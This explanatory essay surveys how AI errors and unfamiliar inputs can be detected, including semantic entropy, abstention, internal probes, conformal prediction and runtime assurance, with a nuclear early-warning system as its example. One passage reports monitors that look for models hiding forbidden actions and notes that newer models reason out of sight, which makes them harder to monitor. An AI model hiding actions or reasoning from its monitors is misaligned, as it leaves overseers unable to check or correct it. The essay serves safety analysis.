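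Another signal comes from asking the model the same question several times. Because the model picks words partly at random, a guess is likely to vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), use a second language model to group answers that mean the same thing, and calculate the entropy over the groups. The entropy is zero if ten answers all agree, and about 0.88 bits if seven give one date and three give another. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a method that did not group answers by meaning. The researchers designed the method for arbitrary errors, and it cannot detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

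A model can also abstain, for example by replying that it does not know. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on questions that they should not have answered directly, such as ones with false premises, missing information or no known answer. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at this by an average of 24 per cent, even in mathematics and science, where that training usually improves answers.

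Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models guess when unsure partly because of how they are tested. Most tests award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75 per cent, a wrong answer loses three points, so answering improves the expected score only if the model is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

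OpenAI's article about that paper shows that models of similar accuracy can abstain at very different rates. On the short factual questions, o4-mini abstained on 1 per cent, answered 24 per cent correctly and got 75 per cent wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 per cent, answered 22 per cent correctly and got 26 per cent wrong. Training can therefore turn many, though not all, silent failures into visible refusals.

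Other monitors read a model's internal activity. The simplest is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the numbers inside a language model to predict whether the model's answer is right. Orgad and colleagues found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) that these numbers carry information about errors that does not appear in the answer, but probes trained on one collection of questions did not generalise reliably to others. A probe is also a learned model, so it too can fail on unfamiliar inputs.

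More recent tools translate internal activity into text that people or other models can read. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on these tools on models in use, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them is growing because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Technical primer* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effects and limits as poorly understood.

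Anthropic's monitors look mainly for misconduct, such as an attempt to hide a forbidden action, so their success would not show that they also detect honest mistakes. Some mistakes may leave no sign inside the model. If a balloon and a missile produce almost the same features, as dogs and cats did in Li and colleagues' experiment, a monitor that reads those features cannot distinguish the two objects.

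## Whether a warning can serve as a safety device

The detectors tested so far miss many unfamiliar inputs, but that does not rule out a better one. Some theorems show that no detector works everywhere, and others guarantee reliable warnings under assumptions that engineers can compare with the conditions of a particular use.

### Limits on learning to detect

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) consider detectors that learn only from familiar inputs. They call detection *learnable* for a set of distributions if some training method makes the error approach the lowest achievable level as the number of familiar examples grows, whichever of those distributions occur in use. The error counts both familiar inputs that the model mishandles and out-of-distribution inputs that it accepts.

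Detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is not learnable if they can overlap with familiar ones. Suppose a coarse sensor gives the same reading for a distant missile and a balloon, and the training data contain no balloons. Let α be the fraction of these readings that come from balloons when the detector is in use. A detector that accepts the reading as familiar is wrong with probability α, and one that rejects it is wrong with probability 1 − α. The better choice depends on α, which cannot be estimated from the training data, however many missile tracks they include. If α is 0.9, a detector that accepts the reading has an error rate of 0.9, while one that rejects it has an error rate of 0.1.

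Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, because any finite collection of examples leaves gaps. An input that falls in a gap may belong to a new class or to a familiar kind that the collection happened to miss, so the detector risks an error whether it accepts or rejects the input. Fang and colleagues prove that these gaps make detection unlearnable for many sets of models with a finite *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that the models can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is normally enough to guarantee ordinary learning.

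They prove that when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, standard neural networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Every digital sensor meets this condition. But a small colour image has about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible values, and the guarantee holds only with enough examples, which may be far more than anyone could collect.

Detection is more likely to work if a fixed minimum distance separates familiar inputs from OOD ones. Under some further conditions, a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training examples will then succeed with enough data. The balloon may be such a case, since no missile, aircraft or satellite drifts slowly at 35 kilometres. However, engineers would have to know that the gap exists, and a new type of missile might leave no gap.

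Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) later proved similar impossibility theorems for detectors scored by AUROC, in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) uses a weaker definition of learnability, under which the number of examples needed may depend on the distributions involved. This turns several negative results into positive ones, but engineers who do not know the OOD distribution still cannot tell when they have enough examples.

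### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction guarantees something different. Instead of one label, it gives a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. It works with any classifier:

1. Set aside 99 labelled tracks that played no part in training.
2. Give each one a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to its true label. A high score means a poor fit.
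3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as a threshold. Suppose it is 0.6.
4. For a new track, list every label whose score would be at most 0.6, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.4.

If the new track comes from the same source as the other 99, its true score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of falling in the first 90 places, in which case the list contains the right label. The argument requires *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the 100 tracks is equally probable. It holds however good or bad the classifier is, although a poor classifier will produce long lists.

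The assumption does not hold for a balloon. The model assigns "missile" a softmax probability of 92.6 per cent, so the balloon gets a list with only that label, as a real missile would.

A small shift can lower coverage, the probability that the list contains the right label, only slightly. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the loss by a weighted sum of *total variation distances*. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If 5 per cent of new tracks come from an entirely new class and the rest are familiar, the distance is 0.05, and coverage stays at about 85 per cent or more. For the balloons alone, the distance is 1, so no guarantee remains. The distance is also hard to measure. *Non-exchangeable Conformal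 Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating it directly impractical when the densities are unknown.

In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on records from before February 2020 and tested them on records from after July 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. All eight tasks went through the same shift, and conformal prediction had a coverage target of 90 per cent in each. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points in the least affected task and by 77.1 points in the worst. Standard tests for distribution shift raised an alarm for all eight tasks, and the size of the measured shift had almost no relation to the loss of coverage. In the worst tasks, the models also assigned higher confidence to their wrong answers after the shift.

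Lee found a better predictor: how heavily a model relied on its most important feature. The pattern was clear for gradient-boosted decision trees but much weaker for neural networks.

Another method, *adaptive conformal inference*, adjusts to shift as it goes along. It changes the permitted error rate α after each prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − Zₜ)

Here Zₜ is 1 if the list missed the right label and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the permitted rate from 0.1 to 0.055, so the next list tends to be longer. Whatever the shift, the average miss rate stays close to the target. With these values, there can be no more than 103 misses in the first 1,000 predictions.

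Chencheng Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, proves that without assumptions about how the data will shift, no method can guarantee every prediction unless it gives uselessly wide answers. The method must give its range before the outcome is known, and an unforeseen shift can then put the outcome outside any bounded range. Fang therefore controls the average rate of misses, over either the whole history or a recent window. This guarantee does not restrict which predictions miss. A single miss hardly changes an average over several months, but in early warning it could be the one that matters. The method also has to learn the right answer after each prediction, and no early-warning system has ever had a real nuclear attack to learn from.

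### Guarantees that use the new inputs

Fang and colleagues' impossibility theorems apply to detectors trained only on familiar data. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) give the learner a batch of unlabeled new inputs, along with familiar data, before it selects which of the new inputs to answer. The new inputs may come from any distribution, or from an adversary who knows the classifier.

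Their algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier, then searches for another rule of the same type that agrees with the classifier on the training data but disagrees on many of the new inputs. When it finds one, it abstains on every input where the two disagree and repeats the search. Suppose the classifier labels balloons "missile" and another rule that fits the training data equally well labels them "not a missile". If the new inputs include enough balloons, the algorithm will abstain on them.

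The theorem guarantees that two rates add up to no more than a small number ε: the rate of abstention on familiar inputs, and the rate at which the classifier accepts and mislabels new ones. It rests on three assumptions:

- The correct label for any given input is the same in training and in use, which excludes concept shift.
- The true labelling rule belongs to a known class of rules with a finite VC dimension.
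- A batch of unlabelled inputs from actual use is available.

The theorem bounds the abstention rate on new inputs by the rate on familiar inputs plus the total variation distance between the two distributions. If the distributions do not overlap, that distance is 1, so the algorithm may abstain on every new input. This would be the right response if all the new inputs were of a kind the model had not been trained on.

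The data needed grows quickly as ε shrinks. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ε is about √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of examples. A rule that divides nine measurements with one flat boundary has a VC dimension of 10, so an ε of one in a million would take about 10¹³ labelled tracks and as many new ones. At the Space Force's 6,500 tracks a month, collecting 10¹³ would take about 128 million years. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this square root in general. They also show that if even the best rule in the class makes errors at a rate η, no method can guarantee a combined rate much below √η, which is one in a thousand when η is one in a million.

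In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) let the learner either reject a whole batch of new inputs or accept it and certify a low error rate. The learner must accept the batch if the inputs follow the training distribution. One of their methods compares averages, variances and more complicated statistics of the new inputs with those of the training data, and accepts the batch only if they match. For certain simple kinds of rule, a match proves that a rule with a low error rate on the training data also has a low error rate on the new inputs.

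This approach makes no assumption about the new inputs, but the training data must follow a simple distribution, such as a bell curve. It also covers only simple rules, such as flat boundaries and small decision trees. Under concept shift, if no single rule suits both the old labels and the new ones, no method of this kind can certify a low error rate.

Recent extensions cover more kinds of model. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, 2025) gives the first efficient guarantees for neural networks, including those with one hidden layer. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) speeds up abstention on single inputs for richer logical rules, again with simple training distributions. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies abstention to a sequence of actions, where the learner can hand control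 to an expert.

The restriction on the training data is hard to avoid. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that rejecting whole batches and rejecting single inputs are equally hard if the training distribution can be anything. It follows that neither can be done efficiently, even for flat boundaries, unless a learning problem widely believed to be intractable turns out to be easy. The difficulty disappears for flat boundaries if the learner can ask for the correct labels of inputs it chooses. Engineers could provide those labels for simulated tracks, but nobody could label most artificial images.

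### A batch and a single event

These guarantees depend on comparing many new inputs with many old ones. An example from Goldwasser and colleagues shows what happens to an input that arrives alone. Suppose missiles occupy some unknown range of speeds, and none of the training tracks is a missile. The missiles' range must then lie in a gap between two adjacent speeds in the training data. The learner abstains on any gap that contains more than k new tracks, and labels every other track "not a missile". It makes at most k errors, because all the missiles are in one gap, and the learner labels that gap only if it contains k or fewer tracks. If k is at least 1, the learner labels a missile that arrives alone "not a missile".

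If k is 1 or more, the learner labels a lone missile "not a missile". If k is 0, it must abstain on every new track, since almost any new speed falls between two old ones. So the learner can detect many strange tracks together, but it cannot distinguish a single strange track from an ordinary one whose speed falls between two old speeds.

A test on a whole batch has the same weakness. One balloon among 6,500 tracks changes the share of tracks with any given property by at most 0.015 percentage points, which is less than ordinary variation from month to month. A batch of that size certified to have at most 1 per cent errors could still contain 65 wrong labels.

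The theorems are more useful for changes that persist, such as a badly adjusted sensor or a new kind of satellite launch that happens every week. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that recognising an unusual group of lung scans could be valuable even in hindsight, as it would have been at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. An early-warning system might similarly review each day's tracks and find a problem before it caused a crisis, but that review would come too late for the first missile of a surprise attack.

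### Comparison with a weak link

Donnell's argument about the capacitor and the strong link needs three facts. The fire heats both parts, in the worst case from the strong link's side. The capacitor fails first, at 300°F instead of 1,100°F. And both failure temperatures follow from known properties of the materials. An OOD detector would need to meet the same requirements if engineers were to rely on it as a safety device:

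| Requirement | Capacitor in a fire | OOD detector | Limit on one stored number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the same conditions as the protected part | Yes, if the design allows for direction | Usually | Yes |
| Trips before that part fails | Yes, by 800°F | Not reliably | Yes, for that number |
| Both facts follow from known properties | Yes | No | Yes |

A detector generally meets the first requirement, because it can receive the same track as the classifier. A detector that reads only the classifier's internal features may not meet it, because those features may no longer distinguish a balloon from a missile.

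A warning can easily trip before a wrong label is released, because the computer can calculate the warning score first. But a weak link also has to trip at a lower stress, and no single stress on a learned model corresponds to heat. Distance from the training data is the closest substitute, but a classifier's errors do not begin at any particular distance. It may correctly label a badly blurred image and mislabel a satellite launch that looks just like an old missile test. No distance threshold would stop all the errors and still let useful answers through.

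The requirement about known properties is the hardest to meet. Tests measure a detector's error rate on particular collections of inputs, and the rate can be very different on the next collection. The theorems on abstention provide a mathematical argument, but it relies on assumptions about the distribution of future inputs, which nobody can inspect the way they can inspect a piece of metal.

The last column of the table describes an ordinary software check, such as the comparison with 32,767 that Ariane 5's alignment code lacked. Such a check is closer to a weak link than an OOD detector is. It covers only a hazard that someone has identified, but it works for every value within that hazard.

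Detectors are also active safety features, whereas weak links are passive. Brewer distinguishes passive features, such as a physical barrier, from active ones, such as an air bag, which must do something at the right moment. A detector must calculate a score and send an alarm that something else then acts on. Donnell requires the features critical to nuclear safety to be passive and to fail safe. If a detector loses power, it sends no alarm, just as when an input passes its check.

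Engineers can partly correct this by releasing a label only after the detector approves the input, instead of releasing it unless the detector flags a problem. A detector that stopped working would then block every label. The change doesn't help when a working detector mistakenly approves an unfamiliar input such as the balloon.

### Who checks the detector

A detector also has untested inputs. If it is a learned model, it can fail silently on an unfamiliar track just as the classifier can, and a second detector monitoring the first would have the same problem.

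The regress can end because a checker can be simpler than the thing it checks. A program can reject any "missile" drifting at 35 kilometres by comparing two numbers with fixed limits, without having to recognise missiles, and engineers can prove that it makes the comparison correctly. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in the safety of computer systems, propose ending the regress this way in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They describe layers of guards, each simpler than the one before or different in design. The outer layers may use some machine learning, but the last layer consists of conventional components that engineers understand well enough to assure.

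A checker can also help without being simpler than the model it checks, if the two fail on different inputs. Suppose a classifier mislabels 20 per cent of novel inputs and a detector misses 10 per cent of them. If the two fail independently, 2 per cent of novel inputs lead to a wrong label with no alarm. If the detector misses only inputs that the classifier mislabels, the figure rises to 10 per cent. There is reason to expect some overlap, as with separately written programs, especially if the detector uses the classifier's own features.

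Physical differences are a better basis for independence. Brewer lists ways to keep safety features from failing for the same reason, including different materials, different types of energy and physical separation. A radar and an infrared satellite use different types of energy, so sunlight reflected from clouds can mislead the satellite without producing a radar echo. Two neural networks that read the same infrared image have no such physical difference, even if separate companies built them.

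### Runtime assurance

An alarm does nothing by itself, so a detector needs some fallback to take over.

Engineers call one such arrangement *runtime assurance*. A complicated controller, which may be a learned model, normally runs the machine. A monitor watches the machine's state and switches to a simple backup controller while the backup can still recover the machine. Engineers verify the monitor and the backup but assume nothing about the complicated controller.

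Suppose a learned model drives a car whose top speed is limited to 20 metres a second. The backup does nothing except brake, at 5 metres per second squared:

1. The car needs 20² / (2 × 5), or 40 metres, to stop once it is braking.
2. The monitor and brakes take up to half a second to respond, in which the car covers another 10 metres.
3. If the backup takes over whenever a stationary obstacle is 50 metres ahead, the car will stop in time, whatever the learned model was trying to do.

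The argument resembles Donnell's. It relies on a few measurable properties, and it holds for situations that were absent from the learned model's training. But it assumes that the monitor has the obstacle's correct location and that the brakes and road surface perform as expected. A rangefinder can measure the distance to a wall, but detecting that a row of cones closes a lane is much harder, because some part of the system has to recognise what the cones mean.

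This kind of architecture is central to Bloomfield and Rushby's argument in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025). They would treat AI components as untrusted black boxes and check them from outside while they run. They think trying to make the AI itself trustworthy "typically provides little credible assurance", because nobody knows exactly how it works. They acknowledge that a guard may need AI to perceive its surroundings, and then ask for checkers that are diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor.

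That demand is easier to meet for some tasks than others. A conventional program can check an AI's delivery schedule, since testing a schedule for conflicts is much easier than finding a good one. No similarly easy check exists for the label "missile" on an infrared image. The guard would have to solve much the same problem as the classifier, and showing that it was more reliable on unfamiliar inputs would be subject to all the same limits on testing.

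### When stopping is not safe

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish safe failures from unsafe ones. Their example of a safe failure is a train that stops when it fails, which delays passengers but hurts nobody. A car can often stop too, though stopping in a fast lane is dangerous.

An early-warning system has no safe default comparable to braking. If a detector marks a track as unfamiliar, the system could discard the "missile" label, keep it, or pass the decision to someone else. Discarding the label would miss an attack with a new type of missile, while keeping it could let a balloon set off a false alarm. An adversary who knew that the system discarded such labels could disguise real missiles as unfamiliar objects, and one who knew that it kept them could launch harmless objects to cause alarms.

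Nuclear weapon designers have an easier task in this respect because a weapon need not work after an accident, so the weak link can keep it safe by disabling it. A warning system must detect real attacks and reject false alarms in all conditions, including unfamiliar ones, so switching off part of it would not make it safe.

The choice is less severe for a country that can wait because its submarines would survive a first strike. Its leaders can respond to an uncertain warning by looking for more evidence, which makes delay something like a safe state. Leaders who believe they must launch their missiles before the attack arrives have only minutes. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that strategies based on recovering from failures do not apply directly to systems that are too important to fail, though they suggest using the same methods to detect near misses early.

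Even a correct and timely warning can fail after it is sent. Leveson describes a hazard that analysts found in a fictional interceptor system modelled on the real American one. The control computer sends a "Fire Enable" command when it identifies a threat, and a "Fire Disable" command if the object turns out to be friendly. The commands travel on different channels, so if the first is delayed, it can arrive after the second. The launch station will then treat the enabling command as current, leaving the interceptors ready to fire even though the computer has corrected its mistake.

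### The case for exclusion and the case for limited use

Leveson argues from the historical record for keeping AI out of nuclear command, control and communications. Engineers prevented accidental detonations with simple mechanical devices and avoided software in the most critical functions. Where complex software has worked well, as on the Space Shuttle, it came from detailed requirements, disciplined development and thorough testing. Leveson thinks no such process can assure AI, now or in the foreseeable future, and that designers rarely need AI and choose it because it is fashionable. Models have become far more capable since the essay appeared in 2019, but that does not resolve the objection, which is about whether anyone can justify trusting the system before an unprecedented event.

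Leveson also concedes that it will no longer be possible to avoid software in critical functions. These systems will therefore carry some risk of untested states, and the practical choice is between kinds of software. This does not weaken the case against AI, because conventional programs are easier to specify, verify and repair, but it does mean that a warning system cannot be as simple as a strong link.

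The best argument for limited use starts from the faults of the present systems. Warning systems without modern AI have raised false alarms, as in 1960 and 1983. People get tired and overlook things, and nearly all the events that the Space Force's operators track are false alarms. Agahi sees a benefit in learned models here, because one that spotted a faulty sensor or an innocent explanation could make a mistaken launch less likely.

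Such a model would be safest in a role where its errors cannot remove information. If it can only ask operators to take a second look at a track, and the existing system still shows them every track, a silent failure leaves them with the evidence they would have had without the model. The software in the Space Force trial has a riskier role, because it removes false tracks. If it wrongly discarded the track of a new type of missile, operators might never see it. Engineers could have the software reorder the list of tracks instead of shortening it, but that would save operators much less work.

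Leveson could reply that the adviser's role will not stay limited. Operators who find it right a thousand times may stop checking the tracks it does not mention, and they would then no longer be following the old system in practice. Monitoring can reveal some of this, for example by mixing in test tracks that the model misses and counting how many the operators catch. But such drills would measure reliance on the model only for the kinds of error their designers had thought of. The case for excluding the model is therefore stronger when a missile warning could lead to a launch. Limited use is easier to defend for maintenance, sensor checks or a review of the previous day's data, where there is time to correct an error.

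### Human control

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Human control prevents a classifier from launching missiles by itself, but a person could still launch them because of a classifier's silent failure.

The person needs evidence that does not come through the same model. Suppose a radar would confirm 99 per cent of real attacks but only 1 per cent of the satellite system's false alarms. If the radar shows nothing, the odds of a real attack fall by a factor of about 99. If the second source is only another display of the classifier's output, it will agree with the first whether or not the attack is real, so the odds do not change.

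In 1983, Petrov had some independent evidence from the satellite's visual picture. In the 2026 incident with the Chinese ship, people were in charge throughout, but they acted on a false report that a language model had helped write.

Combining sources, as the Pentagon wants its new alert software to do, can reduce errors. But operators who see only the combined alert and its confidence score may be unable to tell whether two sensors agree or one has given the software bad data. Human control would be a better safeguard if operators could also see each sensor's data separately and had time to check it.
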